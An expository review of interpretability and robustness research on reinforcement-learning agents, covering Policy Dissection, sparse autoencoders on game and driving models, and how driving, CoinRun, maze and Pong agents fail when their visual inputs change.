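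Another experiment set a single channel to different values at one position. Different ranges of values sent the agent towards different objects, as coding by strength predicts. But most of the values that redirected the agent were higher than 99.9% of those in ordinary play. So there is good evidence that a channel's value varies with the object, but weaker evidence that the agent normally uses that value to choose between objects.

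Top-activating frames and ablation have the same limits for such a channel as for a polysemantic one. The results come from one small network in one game, mostly at one point in its training. Researchers haven't established how common this arrangement is in driving agents.

### Letting a person steer a driving agent from inside

In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues controlled a simulated car by changing units inside its driving network. Their method, Policy Dissection, finds individual units that control quantities such as speed, then lets a person set those units by pressing keys. The agent learned by reinforcement learning in the MetaDrive simulator. Two fully connected layers of 256 units process its inputs, which are lidar distances, navigation information and measurements such as its speed and distance from the side of the road. Because the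 agent has no camera or convolutional layers, the experiment is evidence about changing a driving policy from inside, but not about visual features.

To find the units, Li and colleagues recorded five episodes of driving and compared the rhythm of each unit's activity with that of each quantity. A short-time Fourier transform divides a recording into overlapping windows, here 64 time steps long, and measures how strongly each frequency is present in each window. The squared strengths form a spectrogram, SG. For a quantity s, such as speed, the method chooses the unit

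m = arg min over z of the average of ‖SG(z) − SG(s)‖

where z runs over all the units and the average is over the episodes. A unit that rises when the speed falls can match as well as one that rises with it, because the spectrogram ignores the timing within each window. The researchers therefore use the difference in timing afterwards to decide whether raising the unit should increase or reduce the speed. They usually set the strength of the push by trying different values.

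The agent trained on 50 quiet road layouts with about two other cars each. The test used 20 new layouts with about six cars each, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. With the PPO agent, the results were as follows:

| Who controls the car | Success rate | Collisions per episode | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.75 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Agent, with a person taking over the steering and throttle | 0.92 | 0.32 | 30.6 |
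| Agent, with a person activating units | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Person alone | 0.95 | 0.47 | 405.6 |

The units therefore gave people useful control. They were chosen from the recordings alone, so in this case a correlation correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. But the improvement also depended on a person seeing the cones and deciding when to avoid them, so it doesn't show that the agent was failing because it used these units badly. The last column also makes the method look a little better than it is, because a person activates a unit only at the start of a manoeuvre, while someone taking over the controls has to keep driving until the manoeuvre ends.

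Li and colleagues name convolutional networks as a subject for later research. Each channel in the CarRacing encoder has a value at every position, so a researcher applying the method to it would have to decide whether to match the channel's average, its peak or each position separately, a choice that doesn't arise with Li and colleagues' agent.

### Sparse autoencoders

Policy Dissection looks for one unit per quantity. This works poorly when the network spreads a quantity over many units, or uses one unit for several purposes, as polysemantic channels do. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions across the units instead. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, taken from a set that is usually much larger than the number of units. Its encoder turns the activations h into a list of feature strengths z, most of which are zero.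 Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as Dz, where each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. A common form of the loss is

L = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the features used, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts.

Suppose a layer has two channels, with values (3, 4) on some frame, and the autoencoder has learned three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly by using the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a total of 7, or by using the third feature alone at strength 5. The second term is smaller when the total strength is lower, so the autoencoder uses only the third feature. If the channels often take values in this proportion, for instance whenever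 a left kerb is in view, the third feature may detect the kerb, which neither channel does by itself.

Many recent autoencoders replace the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For each frame, they keep the k largest feature strengths and set the rest to zero, and they train mainly to reduce reconstruction error. Some add a term that encourages unused features to become active, because otherwise many may be "dead features" that are never among the k largest.

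Once the autoencoder is trained, researchers can change one entry of z, reconstruct the activations and pass them to the rest of the network. A fair test compares the resulting behaviour with that of the network running on an unaltered reconstruction. The reconstruction is never perfect, so inserting the autoencoder changes the agent's behaviour slightly even without an edit.

A larger set of features doesn't guarantee that each one has a single meaning. Researchers trained autoencoders on two of the Heist agent's convolutional layers, treating each position in the feature maps separately. The agent played about as well on the reconstructed activations as on the originals. But a single learned feature could send the agent towards several objects, depending on the feature's strength, just as the original channels could.

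### Unused features in small game-playing networks

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie tested sparse autoencoders on networks similar to a small driving agent. He trained 24 deep Q-networks (DQNs), each with three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, to play Ms. Pac-Man from single colour frames. For each network, he trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features and k = 50 on the 512 values in the second-to-last layer. The features therefore combine everything the network has extracted from the frame and don't belong to particular places in the image.

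Between about 70% and 85% of the features never activated in 2,500 games. In 17 of the 24 cases, the autoencoder had fewer active features than the layer's 512 units. Fifty features activate on every frame, so if only 450 are ever active, the average one activates on about 11% of frames. DuPlessie considers features that activate on more than roughly 10% of frames unlikely to make sense to a person.

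The number of active features was also related to how well the network played. The weaker players tended to have autoencoders with the fewest or the most active features, and the stronger players tended to fall in between. A curve fitted to the 24 points explained about a third of the variation in average score (R² = 0.332). DuPlessie suggests that the autoencoders may be capturing roughly the right number of features for the game. This is interesting but not established, because the curve is flexible and was fitted to so few networks.

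Feature 748 responds to about 8% of frames, most strongly when the player is leaving the bottom right corner after collecting a power-up. When DuPlessie removed the feature, the network gave higher values to moving down and right. So the feature normally lowers the value of going back to a corner where the player has already scored most of the points.

Feature 63 is harder to interpret. On some frames it encourages the player to continue up and right towards a power-up. On others it encourages moving right and discourages moving left, which may help the player catch a ghost. Ideally, an autoencoder would give these situations separate features. This one had well over a thousand spare features, so lack of room can't explain why it combined them, and DuPlessie leaves the cause open.

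### Sparse features in driving models

In 2026, two studies used sparse autoencoders on end-to-end driving models that learned from recorded drives and choose a path for the next few seconds. The evaluations were open-loop or based on recorded scenes, so they did not capture the full consequences of the edited models' steering. Neither study examined a small convolutional agent trained by online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from the results of its own driving.

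In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 250,000 examples from Waymo's recordings. The model receives one image from the front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and the route intent (go straight, left or right). A vision transformer, whose weights the researchers kept fixed, processes the image. Unlike a convolutional network, a transformer can relate any two parts of the image directly. The rest of the model combines the transformer's output with the other inputs in a list of 384 numbers, proposes 50 paths and picks the one with the best score.

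The autoencoder represents the list of 384 numbers with 384 features, at most 24 of which are active at a time. Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes and found four main groups. They assigned each scene to its most active group and each group to its most common route intent. This identified the intent with 98.3% accuracy, although the grouping itself had not used the intent labels.

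The model receives the intent as an input, so recovering the intent from the features shows that they preserve it in an orderly way, but not that the model inferred it from the road. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight routes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. For these to average 98.3%, more than three quarters of the scenes must have been straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been right that often.

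To measure how much the features depend on the picture, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the model, each with all three intents and with two versions of the car's past motion, stopped and moving steadily. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Route intent alone | 26.1 |
| Past motion alone | 24.0 |
| Intent and past motion in combination | 16.9 |
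| Image alone | 14.3 |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5 |

The image thus plays some part in about a third of the variation. In a combined effect, for example, a red light changes the features more when the car is moving than when it has stopped. The shares depend on the test inputs, and images that differed more might have given the image a larger share. Still, a feature picked at random from this model is at least as likely to reflect the instruction or the car's speed as anything on the road.

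The researchers tested the visual part directly with paired images. An image-editing model changed one thing in a recorded scene, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian. The intent and past motion stayed the same, so any change in the features had to come from the edited image. In one scene, turning the light red strongly changed a few features and replaced a path straight ahead with a full stop. But some edits were flawed. In one, the model added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted parked cars.

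Gagvani and colleagues then raised the values of single features and had the model choose a path again. If a feature becomes stronger when a red light appears, and the model uses it to respond to the light, raising the feature alone should make the car brake more. The direction of the effect matched this expectation in 61% of cases. However, how strongly a feature responded to the edit was a poor predictor of how strongly it affected braking, with a correlation of only 0.172. The researchers note that some visually responsive features don't have a straightforward effect on braking.

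They also compared how the driving varies with a feature in ordinary scenes with how it changes when someone raises that feature. For the car's sideways movement, the two agreed in direction for 59.7% of features. For the curvature of the path, they agreed for only 40.3%, so the association in ordinary scenes gave the wrong direction for most features. Curvature is especially sensitive to small numerical changes, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the result is direct evidence from a driving model that a feature accompanying sharp turns may not cause them.

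### Suppressing features linked to driving errors

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) tried to improve a driving model by removing features. Their main example is GTRS, which scores many possible paths and chooses the best. Its image-processing part includes convolutional layers. Separate outputs predict whether each path would avoid collisions, stay on the road, obey traffic lights and make good progress, so researchers can see which aspect of the driving a feature affects.

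The autoencoder reads the activations just before these outputs. To measure the influence of feature i on output f, Motzkus and Bernhard replace the feature's strength with its average and calculate

influence = average of |f(z) − f(z with z_i replaced by its average)|

They call this activation patching, but in the terms used above it is an ablation to the average, because the new value doesn't come from another particular run.

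Features that respond to a car ahead affected every output, including the one for obeying traffic lights. A car close in front often means a queue at a junction, so the model seems to have learned to associate nearby cars with traffic lights. If so, this shortcut could fail when a car has stopped for another reason. The researchers didn't test such a scene.

For the main experiment, they set three features to zero throughout the test. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. The scores below come from an external evaluation of the chosen paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, and higher is better:

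| Measure | Autoencoder, unedited | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding collisions the car would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time from collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

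The original model, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall. So about 0.03 of the gain only made up for the drop caused by inserting the autoencoder, and the improvement over the original model was about 0.07. That improvement may not come entirely from editing features, because another autoencoder with 1,024 features raised the score to 0.552 without any edits. Evidently, reconstructing the activations differently can change the driving by itself.

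The edit clearly changes which paths the model chooses, but whether it corrected a specific mistake is less clear. Motzkus and Bernhard don't identify what the three features respond to in the image, and they don't report removing other features of similar influence for comparison. The drop in progress suggests that the other scores may have risen because the edited model plans more cautious paths, since a car that covers less ground has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. One could check this by restricting the unedited model to paths with the same progress and seeing whether its other scores rise as much.

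## How do driving agents fail when the picture changes?

Researchers can measure how much an agent depends on appearance by changing the picture without changing the road or the car. In 2020, Tang and colleagues took four agents that already drove well in CarRacing, altered the picture in three ways, and ran each agent for 100 episodes per alteration with no further training.

The PPO agent has a convolutional encoder and was trained by reinforcement learning. The world-model agent's convolutional encoder was trained separately, to compress and reconstruct frames. The genetic agent has the same architecture as the world-model agent, but an evolutionary algorithm trained the whole network on its driving score. The attention agent is Tang and colleagues' own design, and its controller receives only the positions of ten small image patches.

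In the colour test, the software draws two random numbers between −0.2 and 0.2 for each episode. It adds the first to the red, green and blue values of the road and the second to those of the grass, so each surface gets lighter or darker but doesn't turn red or purple. Google Research's *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes the result as brighter or darker scenery. In the bar test, a black bar on each side covers less than a tenth of the frame's width. In the blob test, a red blob stays above and to the right of the car. The car laps anticlockwise, so the blob covers less of the road there than it would on the left.

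The table shows the average scores, with standard deviations:

| Agent | Normal game | Lighter or darker surfaces | Black bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| Attention | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |

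The drop in score varied widely with the agent and the change to the picture. The world-model agent lost 27% of its score in the colour test, which Tang and colleagues don't count as a large drop. It lost 82% with the bars and just over half with the blob. The PPO agent lost 42% in the colour test and only 1% with the blob.

The number of altered pixels doesn't explain this. The colour test changes almost every pixel, while the two bars together cover less than a fifth of the frame. The bars can't be hiding much useful information either, since the attention agent still scored 900 with them.

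Tang and colleagues argue that an encoder trained to reconstruct frames keeps whatever the reconstruction needs, including details that don't matter for driving. When those details change, the controller receives misleading numbers even if the road looks the same. The genetic agent's results partly support this, because it learned its encoder from the driving score and lost only 21% of its score with the bars. But it lost nearly half its score in the colour test, more than the world-model agent did, so training on the driving score didn't make its encoder robust in general. Tang and colleagues tested only one trained agent of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

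Scores also varied widely between episodes. The PPO agent averaged 505, with a standard deviation of 464. A full lap scores a little over 900, so many episodes must have scored close to that and many others near zero or below. The agent probably drove well with some combinations of shades and failed badly with others.

The attention agent did best throughout, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the picture favor an agent that ignores most of it, and that they didn't alter the objects the attention agent relies on. When they replaced the grass with random noise, the attention agent's score fell to −58.

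### What a new colour does to one channel

A colour change can remove a feature. In a constructed example, a channel's filter covers a single pixel, with weights of −0.5 on red, 1 on green and −0.5 on blue. The network replaces negative sums with zero, as before.

| Surface | Red, green, blue | Weighted sum | Channel's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Grey road | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
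| Purple grass | 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Green grass, 0.1 brighter | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Grey road, 0.1 brighter | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The channel separates green grass from road, but when the grass is purple its output is zero on both, so the edge of the road disappears from its feature map. Brightening the picture by adding the same amount to all three colours has no effect, because the channel's three weights add up to zero.

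Purple grass may also activate a channel that was silent in training. With the opposite weights (0.5, −1 and 0.5), a channel outputs zero on green grass and on the road, but 0.4 across an entire purple field. Later layers then receive a strong signal that they were never trained to handle.

Neither of these channels would react to Tang and colleagues' colour test, because the test adds the same number to all three colours of a surface. The PPO agent's score still fell by 42%, so at least part of its driving must depend on channels that respond to brightness. For example, a channel with a weight of one third on each colour would output about 0.53 on grass and 0.40 on road. If the test darkens the grass by 0.2 and lightens the road by 0.2, the outputs become 0.33 and 0.60, which reverses the contrast. With these colours, the test's random numbers would make the grass darker than the road in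 about 22% of episodes.

### How small errors grow

When a channel responds differently, the steering may change only slightly, but the car's new position then changes the next frame. Suppose that in unfamiliar light the car's heading drifts a further 0.1 degrees off course each frame, and the car moves one metre per frame. After 10 frames, the car is about 10 centimetres off its line. After 50 frames, it's about 2.2 metres off, more than 20 times as far, because the heading error grows with every frame.

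An agent that detects the drift can steer back, so errors don't have to grow like this. But it must use the same altered picture to do so. If the colours change and the car also strays, both the view and the colours are unfamiliar, and the agent's next action is even less reliable.

The car can reach unfamiliar situations even if the picture doesn't change. Vasco and colleagues tested their Monza agents in four other cars, two slower and two faster than the one used in training. The agents did better in the slower cars and generally did worse as power increased. The researchers suggest that the faster cars reached speeds the agents had never experienced.

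Errors lead to failure faster in some tasks than in others. *R3L* (2024) describes CarRacing as forgiving because the policy can make up for a mistake with its next few actions, whereas a small mistake in an Atari game can lose the game. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, suspect that LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, is also unforgiving. Both papers offer this explanation for their scores but don't test it separately.

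Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical limit on how much return an agent can lose when only the picture changes. Let α be the largest difference between the agent's action probabilities on the normal and the altered picture of the same situation, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no action in common). Let ε be the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any action has. Let γ be the discount, which multiplies the weight of the reward with each further step into the future. Their limit is

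lost return ≤ 2εγα² / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so even small changes to the policy could lose the agent many points. However, the formula can't be right when α is very small. Suppose an agent picks a wrong action in 1% of frames because of the altered picture, and each wrong action loses one point with no later consequences. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 points in total, but the formula gives a maximum loss of 0.018.

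A valid limit is 2εα/(1 − γ). Here ε includes the growth of errors, because an action's advantage includes everything that follows from it. A wrong steering command has almost no effect on a wide straight, but the same command at the outside edge of a bend can lose the agent the rest of the lap.

### Rain, low sun and new tracks

Sun and colleagues also measured how far camera-based agents get in changed weather. They trained four kinds of agent by reinforcement learning on a highway in the CARLA simulator, always at noon in clear weather. The goal was to drive as far as possible in 1,000 steps without a collision. SAC is a standard algorithm with no special protection against visual changes. SVEA, SGQN and the researchers' own method, SCPL, also use altered copies of the images in training. The table shows the average distance driven without a collision, for which the researchers give no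 unit:

| Weather | SAC | SVEA | SGQN | SCPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 472 | 297 | 614 | 643 |
| Wet noon | 468 | 353 | 473 | 564 |
| Heavy rain, noon | 306 | 268 | 406 | 442 |
| Wet sunset | 23 | 125 | 39 | 271 |
| Light rain, sunset | 45 | 22 | 59 | 243 |
| Moderate rain, sunset | 44 | 42 | 63 | 242 |

Sunset reduced driving distance far more than rain did. SAC's distance was about the same at wet noon as in training, but it fell 35% in heavy rain and 95% at wet sunset. Even SCPL's distance fell 58% at wet sunset. Slippery roads are unlikely to be the main cause, since the road is also wet at wet noon. A low sun changes colours, shadows and overall brightness together, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

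A single collision ends the count, so one wrong turn near the start is enough to produce a very short distance, even if the agent read most of the frames correctly.

The results also depend on the conditions the agent was trained in. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes studies that train agents in mild weather and test them in heavy rain or at sunset, and one that trains in the late evening and tests at clear noon or in hard rain. Noon may be the difficult condition for an agent trained in the evening, so distances from different studies can't be compared directly.

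Fog and darkness can completely hide the road from the camera. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a CARLA driving agent, trained by imitation on ordinary camera images, in heavy fog and in glare at night. Adding thermal information to the agent's input raised its success rate by 38.7 to 44.1 percentage points without any retraining, and the gain was similar in a town the agent had never seen. The agent could evidently drive much better in these conditions when it had a clearer picture.

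There is less evidence about new race tracks. *Learn 2 Rage* (Mares, Podgorski and Reid, 2024) describes the winning entry in a 2022 contest whose final round took place on an unfamiliar track. The team first used reinforcement learning to train agents to drive from compressed camera images, and warned that such agents tend to overfit to the look of the training track. But none of these agents completed a track without a safety infraction, so the results can't show how much new scenery would have hurt their driving. The team won with a network that marks the road surface and hand-written rules that steer along it, and had adapted the network to the new track during the hour of practice the contest allowed.

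### Not detecting, not responding, or following the wrong cue

An agent can drive into an obstacle because it doesn't detect it, or because it detects it but doesn't respond. It can also drive competently but follow a cue that leads it to the wrong place. A score or a distance doesn't distinguish between these failures.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, found examples of all of them. They tested seven driving models in CARLA on 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. The success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. A rule-based driver with full information about its surroundings succeeded on 95.3% of them, so nearly all were solvable. The models learned by imitation, and most are much larger than a CarRacing agent, so these results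 are weak evidence about small agents trained by reinforcement learning.

One of the models, TransFuser++, combines a camera with lidar and draws boxes around the objects it detects. It drove into unfamiliar obstacles that it had failed to detect, drawing no boxes around them even though they were plainly visible in its lidar data. Animals caused similar failures. TransFuser++ and another model, HiP-AD, were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose build is closer to a pedestrian's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

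When vehicles blocked the whole road, TransFuser++ drew a box around one of them but still planned to drive on at full speed, so it failed to act on a vehicle it had detected. The problem is even clearer in PlanT 2.0, which has no camera and receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so better vision couldn't have prevented its failure. On blocked roads, its combined score for driving quality and success fell by 69.5%, more than that of any other model the researchers examined closely.

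The boxes an agent draws around objects are only an indirect guide to what its steering depends on. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD sometimes drew a parked car's box facing the wrong way but still steered around the car.

Ricciardi and colleagues' experiment with CarRacing agents shows more directly that a network can contain the information it needs and still drive badly. They trained agents on green, red or blue backgrounds, then joined the convolutional encoder of one agent to the later layers of another. An encoder trained on red, joined to later layers trained on green, averaged a score of 157. Inserting a fixed linear conversion between the two parts, fitted on matching frames, raised the average to 859. The encoder must therefore have been supplying enough information about the road, but in a form the later layers couldn't use.

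Separate training is enough to cause this mismatch between encodings, even without a change of colour. When Ricciardi and colleagues joined parts of two agents that had both trained on green grass, the average was still only 175. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also compares about 800 matching CarRacing frames with green and red grass, and finds that agents encode the two versions very differently.

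In *Fail2Drive*, a model followed the wrong cue when a wall across the road had a photograph of a road printed on it. The model, SimLingo, which drives from a single front camera, adjusted its path to the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in it. The researchers examined four models closely, and the combined scores of all four fell from around 100 to 0 on routes with walls. But the models also failed at the one wall in five that had no road printed on it, so the photograph doesn't fully explain the failures.

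Some models had also learned to avoid roadworks by relying on their usual markings. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the road, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where a cone usually would. Putting snow or stickers on stop signs made no difference to three of the four models. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs but more often stopped too far from the line.

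Tang and colleagues' attention agent made a similar mistake in CarRacing. When they drew a second lane beside the real one and changed its blue value, the agent crossed over and drove along the false lane.

The car's path can therefore help identify the failure. Suppose the black bars make a CarRacing agent miss a left bend. If the car goes straight on, the agent may not have detected the bend or responded to it. If the car smoothly follows the inner edge of a bar, the agent has probably mistaken that edge for the side of the road.

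## Can inspecting the features explain a failure on changed inputs?

Inspecting the features can partly explain such failures. Researchers have identified the cue behind several failures and sometimes used it to predict new ones. But in the cases below, they did not repair a failing convolutional agent by changing its activations or weights so that it could handle the changed input.

A full explanation of a failure should identify the feature that went wrong, predict which other changes to the input will cause the same failure, and specify an internal repair that restores the agent's behaviour.

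The constructed grass channel from the previous section, with weights of −0.5, 1 and −0.5 on red, green and blue, shows what a prediction looks like. Suppose an agent leaves the road when the grass turns purple, and someone blames this channel because it has gone silent. Its weights then imply what should happen with other colours:

| Grass | Red, green, blue | Channel's output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
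| Ordinary green | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4 | Drives normally |
| Dark green | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 | Drives normally |
| Yellow | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2 | May cope |
| Blue | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0 | Leaves the road |

The explanation is wrong if the agent drives well on blue grass, and at best incomplete if the agent also crashes on dark green grass. If the silent channel causes the failure, setting its output back to 0.4 on purple grass should get the car round the track.

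### Why the CoinRun agent fails

"Understanding RL Vision" (2020) labels the features of a convolutional agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, and also uses them to examine the agent's mistakes. The agent fails fewer than one level in a hundred. The paper goes through some of these failures frame by frame, using an overlay that shows where each feature raised or lowered the value estimate.

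In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. With the buzzsaw hidden, the agent drifted too far to the right and could not avoid it when it reappeared. In another, the platform the agent was about to land on moved below the frame, and the agent fell short of it. In a third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy.

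The agent chooses each action from a single frame, so it can't remember an object that has just gone out of sight. Repairing the buzzsaw detector wouldn't help, because even a perfect detector can't respond to a hidden buzzsaw. If this explanation is right, hiding other obstacles at the wrong moment will cause similar crashes. The researchers didn't test this, although crashes became common when they made buzzsaws invisible.

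They also looked for sudden errors in the value estimate, and found two cases in which a feature responded to an object that wasn't there, which they called hallucinations. In one, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin, and the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame. In the other, the network mistook the grey-blue agent crouching against a mottled background for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%.

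Both explanations involve a specific feature and would be easy to test, for example by pasting the yellow-brown shape beside walls in other levels. But the errors were too brief to affect what the agent did, so the explanations account for mistakes in the value estimate, not failures in the game. The buzzsaw case also exposed a weakness in the method. Most features made large positive and negative contributions at once in that frame, and a significant part of the total came from outside the labelled features. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

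### When the coin moves

All these mistakes happened in the ordinary game, where the coin is always at the far right of the level. Other researchers later trained similar agents and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent from 2020 did the same, even though it had a feature that detected coins and raised the value estimate.

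When the later researchers repeated the feature analysis with the coin moved, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. No feature detected coins regardless of their surroundings. Several responded to coins, but some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers plotted the value estimate for only one episode, in which it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than when the coin did.

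An arithmetic example from the 2020 work helps explain this. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three versions would be right on every training level, but a coin alone would raise their estimates by 1, 3 and 0 points respectively.

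Researchers can use an overlay to tell these networks apart only if the coin's contribution stays the same when the wall is absent, and in the CoinRun agent it evidently changed. The agent also doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions, so even a correct account of the estimate might not predict where the agent runs. Researchers had a reasonable label for a feature in the ordinary game, but the label didn't indicate what would happen in the changed one.

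### Which colour values does a maze agent use?

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) made better predictions about maze agents without looking inside the network. In an earlier experiment, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line were given a red line and a yellow gem instead. They went for the gem, apparently because they had learned the goal's colour and not its shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 convolutional agents with PPO. Using small mazes without dead ends and objects in pure colours cut the training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes.

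In an image, yellow is a combination of red and green, so a yellow line shows up in both the red and the green values. These sets of input values are called colour channels, and they are different from the learned channels of a convolutional layer. An agent can find the line through either colour channel, and the reward doesn't favour one over the other. On a black background, the choice determines which objects the agent can detect later:

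| Colour channel the agent uses | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Detects only the gem | Detects both |
| Red | Detects both | Detects only the gem |

An agent that uses the green channel should go for the gem in the first test, which looks like a preference for colour. In the second test it detects both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it then prefers the line, which looks like a preference for shape. The same agent can therefore seem to have learned either preference, depending on which colours the experimenters choose.

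The researchers first trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent on 1,000 new mazes with textured backgrounds. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. The researchers then trained and tested another 100 agents on black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green line, though many had no strong preference.

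If the colour channel explains these choices, an agent's preference between the red and green lines should predict its preference between the red line and the yellow gem. It did, with an R² of 0.56, which left 44% of the variation between agents unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, which doesn't fit the explanation because the gem contains as much green as the green line.

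This explanation correctly links behaviour in one test to behaviour in another, across many agents. But it identifies a property of the input rather than a feature in the network, and the researchers didn't try to repair the network internally. Comparing the first-layer weights of the two groups would be a quick check. Agents that prefer the green line should generally have larger weights on the green values.

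### Pong agents that follow the wrong paddle

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the heights of that paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by following the computer's paddle instead of the ball.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) raised this possibility for agents that used a small network with one hidden layer. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often won 21 points, and seemed to play much better than agents whose opponent tracked the ball only when it was approaching. The paper suggests that the first group was using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, and describes those agents as unsuitable for playing against people.

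Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found direct evidence of the shortcut in a different kind of agent. This agent receives object positions, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses its action with a decision tree that a person can read. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle was the more reliable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

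They then tested whether convolutional agents trained with PPO had the same weakness. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this weakness, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they might for an agent that follows the ball.

A second test, LazyEnemy, is more specific. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the program resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still. Every frame still contains the usual objects, and only the relation between the ball and the opponent's paddle has changed. An invisible opponent, by contrast,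 could confuse an agent simply because the picture looks unfamiliar.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for LazyEnemy, a variant of Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21. A convolutional PPO agent trained on ordinary frames fell from 21 in the original game to −4.38 in LazyEnemy. An agent that received the objects' properties as numbers fell to −21, so better vision alone doesn't prevent the failure. But a convolutional agent trained on frames with everything except the objects blacked out still scored 20, even though the opponent's paddle remained visible.

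The researchers explain this by saying that convolution favours cues that are close together, and the ball is the object that touches the agent's paddle. That can't be the whole reason, because the agent that failed was also convolutional. Whatever the reason, an agent doesn't necessarily learn an available shortcut.

A lower score could also mean that the changed game is harder. The study that described LazyEnemy tested this by having about 130 people each practise one of 15 Atari games and then play a changed version. People did better on 13 of the changed games. The most robust of the standard reinforcement learning agents lost more than half its performance on 10 of them, so greater difficulty can't explain most of the failures. The researchers conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but an agent might also fail because it has never encountered the new situation. There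 is evidence for a particular shortcut in Pong, but a drop in score in another game doesn't identify one.

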